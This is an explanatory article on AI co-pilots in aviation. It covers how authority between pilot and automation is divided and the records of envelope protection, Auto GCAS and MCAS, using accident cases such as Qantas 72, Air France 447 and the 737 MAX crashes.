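# When an AI co-pilot should override a human pilot: autonomy, incapacity, malice and trust in shared flight

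## How do a human pilot and an AI co-pilot share a flight?

An AI co-pilot is an automated system that does some of the work of an aircraft's second pilot, such as watching the instruments, advising, talking to air traffic control or flying. In cooperative flight, the system and a human pilot both monitor the aircraft, and both can control it. Airliners have carried automation for decades, but the crew sets up the autopilot, watches it and switches it off. Several companies now want a machine to take a crew member's place, partly so that aircraft can fly with fewer pilots than today's rules require. Europe's aviation regulator has studied these reduced-crew operations for airliners.

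An AI co-pilot will sometimes send one command to the controls while the pilot sends another, and the aircraft can follow only one. The one whose command it follows has final authority. The law gives that authority to the pilot in command, but engineers can wire and program an aircraft so that a machine has it instead.

### What the second pilot does

An airline cockpit has two roles. The pilot flying controls the flight path, while the pilot monitoring watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA by the avionics maker Honeywell and the research institute SRI International, that the two pilots swap roles, so each must be able to do both jobs. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The US Federal Aviation Administration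 (FAA) objected to this name in its advisory circular *AC 120-71A* (2003), because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all showed how important monitoring was. By 2017, the FAA had put monitoring in the title of its *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers*.

Crew resource management is the trained practice by which a crew shares information, questions decisions and divides work. Alves and colleagues say the recommendation to adopt it stems from the 1978 crash of United flight 173. The practice relies on written procedures. According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000), good coordination depends on the crew sharing a mental model of each task, and that model comes from the procedures. When both pilots know what should happen next, either can notice if it doesn't.

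When one crew member notices a problem, they have to speak up and the others have to listen. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, cite the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which junior crew members' reluctance to challenge the KLM captain was a contributing factor. Alves and colleagues cite the reverse failure, Air India flight 855 in 1978, where the pilot flying held to a wrong picture of the situation although his colleagues tried to correct it. They also draw on a study of incident reports from two-pilot crews, which sorted breakdowns in joint decisions by whether the pilots expected different actions, held different information, or judged the same information differently. Differences of judgement were significantly harder to resolve than the other two. This is discouraging for designers of AI co-pilots, because a machine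 can send a pilot its data instantly and still fail to persuade him.

Two human pilots can also miss the same error. Alves and colleagues describe a Q400 turboprop crew climbing through bad weather, with one pilot preoccupied with finding clear air and the other with a faulty radio frequency. Neither reset his altimeter from the local pressure, 29.11 inches of mercury, to the standard 29.92, so their altitude readings were off by roughly 800 feet. A controller caught the error by asking for their altitude. A review that Alves and colleagues cite found mistakes in dividing or ordering tasks in 79 of 324 accidents and 231 of 470 incidents.

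Still, a crew loses a good deal when it goes from two pilots to one. Alves and colleagues suggest that the second opinion is an essential reason for having two pilots, and possibly the only one. A second pilot can also take the controls while the first deals with a failure, and can notice if the first looks ill. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper on electric air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues grant that a single pilot may be better off with advanced automation than without it, but that pilot still lacks a second pilot and the crew resource management that two people practise.

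### When the automation lets go

Conventional automation consists of systems with narrow jobs. An autopilot holds a course or altitude, an autothrottle holds a speed, and a flight management computer follows a route, while the pilots coordinate them. When a system encounters conditions it wasn't certified for, such as too many contradictory sensor readings, it disconnects and a human takes over.

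This arrangement is sensible in many ways. The machine's job stays small enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and nobody has to program a response to every emergency, because pilots can work out their own. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots headed off a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those malfunction cases no checklist or procedure existed. So in roughly a quarter of the incidents, the crew handled a malfunction without written instructions. The sample contains only flights that pilots saved, so it can't show how often they fail, but it does show how much the arrangement relies on pilots to handle problems that no procedure covers.

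According to Alves and colleagues, safety assessments of autopilots and similar systems largely assume that disconnecting is safe. With only one pilot aboard, it can be dangerous. The pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire, or he may have left the flight deck. Alves and colleagues imagine a controller ordering a climb while the pilot is away. He returns to find the aircraft climbing and demands control so he can take it back to its earlier altitude. The machine has better information than he does, so handing over at once would be a mistake. The pilot may also be unconscious, in which case no one is flying the aircraft once the autopilot disconnects.

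Even a crew that is awake and in its seats can struggle. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, and Alves and colleagues treat its loss as a sign that the assumption was weaker than engineers had believed. Sellen and Horvitz describe China Airlines flight 006 in 1985, where reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure helped disorient the pilot and the Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to explain why. People relieved of work by automation have been attending to something else, and must rebuild their understanding of the situation when they have the least time to do so. They also cite a classic experiment in which even motivated people could not watch for rare events with full attention for much more than half an hour. Neogi and colleagues reasonably point out that the evidence shows people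 are poor *passive* monitors, which is partly the fault of the jobs designers give them.

If a human pilot can't be relied on to take over, the automated system has to keep working after something has failed. Engineers call this "fail-operational", as opposed to "fail-stop". It makes the required reliability harder to achieve, because safety analysts often assume that a critical system must work for only a few minutes, such as during the landing. With a constant failure rate λ per hour, the chance of a failure in *t* hours is about λ*t* when that number is small, so a system that must work throughout a ten-hour flight is about 120 times as likely to fail when needed as the same system needed for five minutes.

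### Four machines with one name

Sellen and Horvitz, who work at Microsoft and write mainly about office software, take the word "co-pilot" to imply a partner that is subservient to the pilot and can also serve as a back-up, taking over tasks as needed. An AI co-pilot can fill both roles in most situations, but not when the pilot needs a back-up and refuses one. Asking what a given AI co-pilot does when the pilot refuses or does not respond helps clarify its actual role.

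An adviser gives the crew information or recommendations about what is outside the aircraft or what their options are. If the pilot ignores it, nothing further happens. Daedalean's PilotEye, a camera-based aid for detecting hazards and avoiding collisions, is an adviser as long as it only informs. Siff (2026) discusses PilotEye in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* and counts more than a dozen companies working on AI products for cockpits, some already on sale.

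A monitor checks the conduct of the flight and raises an alarm without being asked. Conventional automated systems, such as ground-proximity warnings, have long done this. Alves and colleagues propose a broader safe-flight monitor that would check both the human and the AI co-pilot against a simple model. One of its rules might be that the landing gear should be retracted above 5,000 feet over the ground or 250 knots, except in emergencies. The pilot could override the alarm and register his disagreement for engineers to study afterwards. A pure monitor keeps sounding if it is ignored, but it cannot move the controls.

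A system that flies on authorisation does move them, once the pilot has agreed. Refusal or silence leaves the aircraft on its present course.

In the last kind, machine override, the automated system can block, change or replace a pilot's command without being asked. This already exists in conventional form as envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within its structural and aerodynamic limits whatever the pilot does with the stick. Alves and colleagues note incidents in which the protection caused the trouble or prevented the crew from recovering. An AI co-pilot meant to rescue an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed would have to be of this kind, because the pilot could not authorise it to take control.

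### The projects in late 2026

Merlin, a company in Boston, offers the best-documented example of a machine that flies with a pilot's authorisation. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* reported this year from aboard its test aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine turboprop. The test pilot kept his hands off the controls during take-off. The system listened to a mock air traffic controller, answered over the radio in a synthetic voice, and turned to a new course when the pilot said "Authorize". It later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind. Merlin (2026) says it made its first fully automated take-offs on 11 and 21 April, one in the United States and one in New Zealand. Its second-quarter results report an autonomous landing at Oshkosh, Wisconsin, on 17 July (Merlin, 2026). The claims about these take-offs and the Oshkosh landing come from the company itself. The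 flight CNN described tested the system's flying skill, but because a willing test pilot approved each change of course, it shows little about how pilot and system would handle a dispute.

In describing its certification programme, Merlin mentions machine learning in connection with understanding speech. AVweb's *Merlin Advances Toward Certification With New Zealand's CAA* reported in October 2025 that the regulator had formally evaluated about half of the flight control software. In August 2026 Merlin (2026) announced the next stage, which confirms that the software of the flight control computer and the communication system has passed tests against its requirements. The company and the regulator have also agreed on what evidence would show that the speech processing is safe, but that agreement does not itself establish its safety. The final stages of certification were still to come.

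The larger projects are further from flight. Merlin is adapting the system to the C-130J, a four-engine military transport, for US Special Operations Command, with the aim of smaller crews. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*, reported on 10 November that the design reviews were complete and that the next phase would examine how crews interact with the system and how it responds to failures. Installation and ground tests were still to come, and Merlin had given no date for a flight. For cargo airliners, Merlin (2026) describes a machine that manages systems, monitors the environment and handles communications while the crew concentrates on judgement. This plan divides the work but would leave open what happens when the crew's judgement conflicts with the machine's output.

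US Africa Command has ordered a demonstration with no pilot aboard for the AI to cooperate with or overrule. Ryan (2026), in *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*, describes a Caravan that is to collect simulated casualties in Morocco without continuous control from the ground, early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2026. Joby Aviation and Reliable Robotics have also flown Caravans autonomously under US Air Force contracts.

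Merlin's chief executive told CNN that pilotless passenger flights remain far away and that the aim for now is to put AI beside human pilots and build trust. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union with more than 79,000 members, responded that the most important safety feature of any airline flight will always be two well-trained and rested pilots. Both men have a stake in the issue. Neither position explains how a pilot flying with an AI co-pilot develops what researchers call calibrated trust, meaning the right amount of trust in the machine.

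### Why a level of automation does not settle a dispute

Engineers often describe automation on a scale of levels, from a human doing the work at the low end to the machine doing it at the high end. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a well-known scale, and the Society of Automotive Engineers derived another for cars. Alves and colleagues place their imagined co-pilot at levels 8 to 9 of the first scale and 3 to 4 of the second, because systems that still share the task with a person raise some of the hardest problems.

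A single autonomy level for a whole aircraft gives a pilot little information, though. Alves and colleagues say that calling a system autonomous is meaningless unless the function is named. The same machine might answer the radio by itself, wait for consent before a turn and have no part in handling an engine fire.

A deeper problem is that the number measures how much the machine can do alone, while the outcome of a dispute depends on who can stop whom. An aircraft that flies itself from runway to runway but gives up control when the pilot presses a button would sit near the top of any ladder of autonomy, yet it has no final authority. A crude limiter that stops the nose from rising past a certain angle, and that the pilot cannot switch off, is hardly autonomous, but it always overrides the pilot on that one matter. Making a machine more capable also doesn't automatically give it more authority.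 In an example from Alves and colleagues, better object recognition need not mean that the machine may steer around the object.

Alves and colleagues warn that if designers leave authority vague, one party may act when the other doesn't expect it, each may believe the other is in charge, or both may try to command at once. Neogi and colleagues add that even when everyone knows the arrangement, a pilot who answers for the result of a task the machine performs has the new work of monitoring the machine.

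### One descent, three explanations

Alves and colleagues describe an incident taken from pilots' reports. A Boeing 737 was approaching Jacksonville, Florida, in good visibility, and the captain, who was flying, was practising a satellite-guided approach for the first time. He changed the autopilot's mode without realising it. The aircraft left its course and began to descend too early. The first officer pointed out the mode change, then told the captain several times to stop descending and climb, but he did not respond. The aircraft was down to about 1,700 feet where the chart called for 2,600. The crew recovered only after warnings from the ground-proximity system and the controller, and then flew a visual approach.

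On the same flight, an AI co-pilot that can take control without being asked could replace the first officer. It would have the height, the chart, a terrain map and a series of warnings that the captain had not answered.

The pilot may be right. Perhaps he can see the ground and the machine's altitude reading is wrong, or there is smoke in the cockpit and he is descending on purpose, too busy to explain. If the machine took the controls then, it would be a false takeover, an override of a pilot who was fit and acting properly. He may instead be unfit because he is short of oxygen, unconscious, or, like the captain at Jacksonville, so fixed on a procedure that he no longer hears what anyone tells him. The machine should then take over, and perhaps return control once he has recovered. Failing to act would be a missed takeover. Or he may intend to crash, in which case the machine must take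 over and not return control, however sensible his answers sound.

The height, the chart and the unanswered warnings fit all of these cases. With the aircraft 1,000 feet above the ground and descending at 1,500 feet a minute, the AI co-pilot has less than 40 seconds to determine which case applies.

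## Which automatic systems already overrule pilots, and what is their record?

At Jacksonville, an AI co-pilot would have had less than 40 seconds to work out whether the captain was right, unfit or malicious. The automatic systems that overrule pilots today measure what the aircraft is doing and act when it reaches a limit, without assessing the pilot's judgement, fitness or intentions. They are also conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, not rules learned from data.

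Three automatic systems that already overrule pilots have records worth examining: the envelope protection on modern airliners, the ground collision avoidance system on American fighters, and MCAS, the software involved in both fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Hard limits and limits a pilot can overpower

Envelope protection enforces a set of limits called the aircraft's flight envelope. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so software can alter a command before the surfaces move.

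On an Airbus A330, pulling the stick back doesn't directly set the angle of the elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. It requests a load factor *n*, the ratio of the wings' lift to the aircraft's weight, which is 1 g in level flight. With the wing's slats retracted, the computers accept nothing above 2.5 g or below −1 g. In simplified form:

*n* commanded = min(2.5, max(−1, *n* requested))

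Other limits keep the nose between 15° below the horizon and 30° above it, and restrict bank and speed. One of the most important limits applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. As the aircraft nears that angle, the computers prevent any further increase, however hard the pilot pulls back. A related function can push the engines to full take-off thrust, regardless of where the pilot has set the thrust levers.

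The crew cannot overpower these limits with the stick, but they can remove some or all of them by switching the flight computers to a different "control law", the set of rules for turning stick movements into control-surface movements. Certain failures have the same effect. A hard limit is therefore available only while its sensors are working, which is when a crew is least likely to need it. On Air France flight 447, iced-up airspeed probes gave conflicting readings, which removed the stall protection, and the crew then stalled the aircraft.

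Boeing took another approach with the 777. As the pilot nears a limit, motors push back on the control column with growing force. This warns the pilot of the danger, but pulling hard enough overcomes the force, so the pilot keeps final authority.

The case for the hard limit is that it lets a pilot react at once. After a ground-proximity warning, an A320 pilot can pull the stick all the way back. Without the protection, the pilot would have to approach the limit gradually for fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft, and very few airline pilots have ever flown at 2.5 g. When US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds in 2009, the captain could hold the stick fully back just above the Hudson River without risking a stall. American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300, had no such limit, and in 2001 its pilot's excessive rudder movements broke off the fin.

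The case for letting pilots exceed the limits rests on emergencies that designers did not foresee. The crew of China Airlines flight 006 pulled out of a dive at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice what the aircraft was built for. They damaged the tail but recovered at about 10,000 feet. A hard limit would have prevented that pull. Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have held it level after the engine failure. This is a fair answer about that flight, but an aircraft can leave its flight envelope for other reasons. In 1994, the crew of a FedEx DC-10 maneuvered violently to keep a hijacker off balance, and a computer that capped their commands might have helped the hijacker.

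The choice depends on how often pilots exceed the envelope by mistake and how often they need to exceed it on purpose. In airline flying, mistakes are probably much more common, which favours Airbus. But this assumes the computers have correct data about where the aircraft is within its envelope.

### When the data were false

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units supply the flight computers with airspeed, angle of attack and attitude. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced the upset that followed to a gap in the logic meant to reject bad data.

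The computers compared three independent angle-of-attack values. When the three were consistent, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike very well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. If the first unit read 50° and the other two correctly read 2°, for example, the average of the first two would be 26°, far above a normal cruising angle.

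For the first two minutes the crew faced only warnings. According to the ATSB, the autopilot disconnected, and brief stall and overspeed alarms sounded repeatedly, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain stopped relying on his own display and used the standby instruments and the first officer's display. Then the nose dropped sharply to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the flight controls did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all before it could climb back. Less than three minutes later the computers pitched it down again, by 3.5°, and the stick had no effect for at least two seconds.

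The faulty command in the first upset lasted less than two seconds, but in that time it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 110 injured among the 303 passengers and nine among the 12 crew, with 12 people seriously hurt. This was a clear case of a false takeover, because the captain was fit, had already spotted the bad data, and made the right input.

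It was also very rare. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pitched an A330 or A340 down. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, but an estimate based on a single event is imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The figure covers only this flaw, so the rate of all false activations must be at least as high. The protection's successes are hard to count because prevented stalls don't lead to accident reports.

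The flaw was within the certification rules, because the ATSB classed the upset as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and one such event in that many hours was an acceptable rate for that category. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulator tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw. Airbus redesigned the logic after the upset. The fault in the reference unit had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, and the investigators never established what triggered it.

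### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over much more of the flying than envelope protection does, but only for a few seconds. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account of the system by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The pilot may have fixated on a target, lost track of which way is up, or blacked out because hard turns in a fighter drain blood from the brain.

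The software uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Lockheed Martin says the software does this at the last instant, and that the pilot can override it.

Some arithmetic shows what "the last instant" means. An aircraft diving at angle *γ* and constant speed *v*, and pulling a load factor *n*, loses this much height before it is level:

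*h* = (*v*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos *γ*)/(*n* − 1)]

At 250 metres per second, about 490 knots, an aircraft needs about 690 feet of height to pull out of a 30° dive at 5 g, and about 2,460 feet from a 60° dive. The system needs more height than this because it may first have to roll the aircraft upright, and it also needs a safety margin. In the steeper dive, the aircraft loses another 710 feet for each second of delay. A machine that starts its pull-up on time can therefore wait until it would be too late for a human who was only beginning to understand the danger.

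In two blackouts near the Nevada Test and Training Range, the system took over at 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. According to the Air Force Safety Center, as reported by Futurism, both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but would have acted too late on their own.

Waiting until the last moment also protects the pilot from interference. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the ground looked close would ruin a ground attack or a low-level flight. The developers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not impeding the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision. By ranking prevention last, the developers accepted some missed takeovers to reduce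 unnecessary ones.

Pilots also influenced this. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a proposal by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to fit the system to airliners, reports that pilots were adamant about keeping final authority and that the team behind the early test aircraft took this into account.

### Counting the saves

The newest count, from the manufacturer, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the automatic ground collision avoidance system. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave this figure when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a slightly lower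 count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's own undated page matches the December figure, but parts of its text date from 2019, so the count may be out of date.

The system saved twelve aircraft in twelve years, about one a year, from a fleet of more than 600 US F-16s that had it when Lockheed Martin wrote that page. These saves are easier to believe than most claims of prevented accidents because the flight data show an aircraft seconds from the ground and a pilot who wasn't pulling up. In the first save, the pilot was conscious and making a steep strafing attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the aircraft recovered just over 500 feet above the ground. *Fruits of Labor*, in the same magazine, describes a training flight in May 2016 in which the system rolled an F-16 upright after its pilot, from an allied nation, lost consciousness.

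A count of saves can't show how often the system acts when it shouldn't, or fails to act when it should. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground, but that figure describes its capability, not its record. Because these crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, preventing 98% of them would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

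Taiwan's air force has flown F-16s without Auto-GCAS, and NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) lists fatal crashes there in 2020 and 2022 after pilots blacked out. In December 2025 another F-16 pilot lost consciousness and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke him. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which make Auto-GCAS hard to install. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* cites reports that installation may last until 2028.

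Before the crash that led to that headline, on 6 January 2026, the pilot had reported that his mission computer had malfunctioned, so he could not see his flight path or determine his altitude. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have acted if that computer had failed, because it uses the computer's data. If he is right, the fault that deprived the pilot of that information would also have disabled the system meant to prevent the crash.

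Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map and does not need to determine the pilot's condition. Lockheed Martin says it protects pilots whether they are distracted, overloaded, incapacitated or unconscious. NOWnews also says the system uses artificial intelligence and concludes that a pilot is incapacitated when he does not respond to a warning, but neither description fits the mechanism well.

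The US Navy's current ground-collision system on its Super Hornets and Growlers only warns and guides the pilot, so it can't help one who has blacked out, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy has decided to install the automatic version, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

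Moving the system to airliners would be harder. NLR reports that engineers see no reason it couldn't be done, but lists interference with standard commercial flying as a hazard to investigate. An airliner limited to 2.5 g would need about 1,790 feet to recover from the same 30° dive at 250 metres per second, 2.6 times as much as at 5 g. The system would therefore have to step in earlier, when the pilot could still have a good reason for the dive. A sudden manoeuvre could also injure passengers who aren't wearing seat belts, as happened on Qantas 72.

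### MCAS

Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct the 737 MAX's handling, not to save it from a crash. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack they tended to lift the nose, so the pilot needed less pull on the column than certification rules require. MCAS corrected this by trimming the nose down when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

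MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail. The pilot's column moves only the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser, and if the stabiliser tilts far enough the elevators can no longer counter it. In the original design a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS, although the aircraft had two. One activation could move the stabiliser 2.5° in just under ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt it with the thumb-operated trim switches, but MCAS started again if the sensor still read high five seconds after he released them. Pulling the column back, which stopped nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. To shut it off permanently, the crew had to flip two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

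Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a replacement sensor had been miscalibrated by 21°. The aircraft had had the same fault the previous evening, when another crew and an off-duty pilot were in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, but their maintenance report left out important symptoms. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The next morning, the captain used his trim switches to hold the nose up through more than 20 MCAS activations. He then gave control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived.

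After that accident Boeing and the FAA reminded crews about the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but the aircraft still crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. According to data published by Ethiopia's investigators, the left sensor jumped to about 75° shortly after take-off while the right one read about 15°. MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units of trim to 2.1. The pilots brought it back only to 2.4, and the next activation took it to 0.4. The pilots returned it to 2.3 and then cut off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. Near the end of the flight the electric trim was working again, which suggests that the crew had switched it back on to help them move the stabiliser. MCAS then moved the stabiliser down a final time.

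Investigators have disagreed about the crew's part in this. The Ethiopian report blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS had played a central role, but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines near take-off thrust while the speed built up. The point about thrust is sound, but it doesn't excuse the design. In 2019 the NTSB itself had found that Boeing tested how pilots responded to an unexpected stabiliser movement without the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. The real crews had to deal with a stall warning shaking the column and conflicting airspeeds. A system that is safe only if the crew diagnoses the problem correctly within seconds is no more reliable than crews are under those conditions.

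MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people within two years of the aircraft entering service. After the first crash, the FAA estimated, in an analysis Congress later made public, that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if the aircraft was not modified. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5°. It allows one activation for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and it limits the stabiliser's movement so that a pilot can always counter it with the column alone. Boeing also had to tell pilots about the system, and pilots had to practise in a simulator.

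### Why the records differ

| | Envelope protection (Airbus A330) | Auto GCAS (F-16) | MCAS (original 737 MAX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Aircraft nears a limit of speed, angle or load | Predicted path meets the ground | High angle of attack, flaps up, flying by hand |
| Sensors | Three reference units, cross-checked | Navigation data and a terrain map | One angle-of-attack sensor |
| Effect on the pilot's command | Caps it, and can pitch the nose down | Replaces it with a roll and a 5 g pull | Moves the stabiliser against it |
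| Can the pilot cancel it? | Not with the stick; only by changing control law | Yes, with an override | Briefly with trim switches; fully with cutout switches |
| Duration | While the aircraft is at the limit | Seconds | Up to ten seconds, repeated without end |
| Record | One pitch-down from the Qantas flaw in over 28 million hours | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, by the maker's count | Two crashes, 346 deaths |

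The rows are not equally good evidence, because the last one puts a manufacturer's count of successes beside official counts of failures. Still, the differences in design explain much of the variation in outcomes.

Auto GCAS has the clearest danger to detect. If the aircraft is seconds from a hillside and nobody is pulling up, almost nothing the pilot might know would justify carrying on. A high angle of attack is much more ambiguous, because the system relies on a sensor to detect it, and a sensor stuck at a high reading looks just like an approaching stall. MCAS was even less closely tied to a clear danger. Boeing added it to improve how the controls felt, yet gave it enough power over the stabiliser to crash the aircraft.

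More sensors help only to the extent that they fail separately. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high during a flight. A system that relies on one sensor has the same chance of being misled. If two sensors must agree and their failures are unrelated, the system will be misled once in 10 billion flights. But if just 1% of the failures come from a shared cause, such as ice or a faulty computer, both sensors will be wrong together about once in 10 million flights. The second sensor then makes the system 100 times safer, rather than 100,000 times. A system with several sensors can also be misled when only one fails. On Qantas 72, one of three units failed, and the software that compared them let its data through.

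The harm a mistaken intervention does depends on how long it lasts. The first false command on Qantas 72 injured over a hundred people, but it ended in under two seconds and left the crew with a flyable aircraft and 36,000 feet of altitude. Each activation of MCAS left the stabiliser wherever it had stopped, so if the crew reversed only part of the movement, the next activation added to what remained. Auto GCAS makes a single manoeuvre away from the ground, so even a mistaken pull-up will usually leave the aircraft with more room to recover.

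Crews could switch MCAS off, so in principle they had more power to stop it than the captain of Qantas 72 had over his flight computers. But the outcome depended on whether a crew who had never heard of the system could connect the alarms with the right pair of switches before they lost control. Designers of any future AI co-pilot must therefore check that a pilot override exists and test whether startled pilots find it in time, with every other warning that the failure would produce going off too.

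None of these systems infers the pilot's intentions, so none can distinguish a malicious pilot from a confused one. An Airbus pilot can fly into a mountain with every protection working, provided he stays inside the flight envelope. An F-16 pilot who wanted to crash could use the override. Emergency automatic landing systems do check the pilot's condition, and take over when he stops responding. At Jacksonville, envelope protection would not have acted, because the 737 was flying normally, except that it was about 900 feet too low. A ground collision system would have pulled up only in the last few seconds, whether the captain was confused, unconscious or trying to crash.

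## What may an AI co-pilot do when no procedure fits?

Today's cockpit automation disconnects when conditions go beyond what its engineers planned for, which leaves a lone pilot to fly the aircraft while already busy with a fire or a fault. Alves and colleagues therefore argue for a never-give-up mode, in which the AI co-pilot keeps flying in conditions beyond its certification, including some for which nobody could certify it.

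The argument is easy to accept when nobody would otherwise fly the aircraft. It is harder to accept when the pilot is able to fly, because the software then has to do better than he would, or at least free him for something more urgent. A lone pilot does seem to need the help. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA by Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), cites simulator tests in which the airspeed readings became unreliable. In those tests, 67% of two-pilot crews noticed the warning that the readings disagreed before a more obvious alarm went off, compared with 33% of single pilots.

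### Air France 447: flying without airspeed

Alves and colleagues build their case on two accidents. When ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, the aircraft was cruising at high altitude, where the range of safe speeds is narrow. An airliner stalls there if it flies too slowly, and shock waves on the wings start to shake it if it flies too fast. The recommended procedure is to hold the pitch and engine thrust constant, because an aircraft in steady cruise will then stay close to its current speed. A procedure therefore existed, but the crew did not follow it and stalled the aircraft.

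An AI co-pilot could have offered to hold pitch and thrust while the pilots looked for the fault. Alves and colleagues think it might have done slightly better than that by combining old airspeed data with the current ground speed, which doesn't depend on the probes. In simplified form:

airspeed now ≈ ground speed now − last known tailwind

Suppose the last good airspeed reading was 480 knots when the ground speed was 510, so the tailwind was 30. If the ground speed later falls to 490, the estimated airspeed is 460. But if the tailwind has dropped to 10 knots, the aircraft is still flying at 480, and software that added thrust would speed it up needlessly. The estimate is wrong by the change in wind, which helps explain why nobody could certify this way of flying as safe.

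Sarter and colleagues describe a human crew that did something similar in 2015, when ExpressJet flight 4291, a 50-seat jet, lost all its air data computers. The pilots followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed but also checked their ground speed and altitude with air traffic control, and they landed safely in San Antonio.

The blocked airspeed probes, the procedure and the stall on Air France 447 are documented. An AI co-pilot could plausibly have held the aircraft steady, since this is a simple control task and ice in the probes doesn't affect the instruments that measure pitch and thrust. Whether it would have saved the flight is conjecture, because the pilots would have had to accept its help and then leave the controls alone.

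### United 232: steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of United flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in cruise. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. According to Sarter and colleagues, the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it.

The crew steered with the two remaining engines, helped by a training captain who happened to be a passenger. More thrust on one side turns the aircraft towards the other, and more thrust on both sides tends to raise the nose. The crew lined up with a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but about 100 feet above the ground the nose and the right wing dropped. The crash killed 111 of the 296 people aboard.

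Investigators later asked other DC-10 pilots to try the same thing in a simulator. The pilots could not control the nose's pitch precisely and had no direct control over airspeed. The NTSB concluded that the damaged aircraft could be flown but not successfully landed on a runway, and that pilots couldn't be trained to land it.

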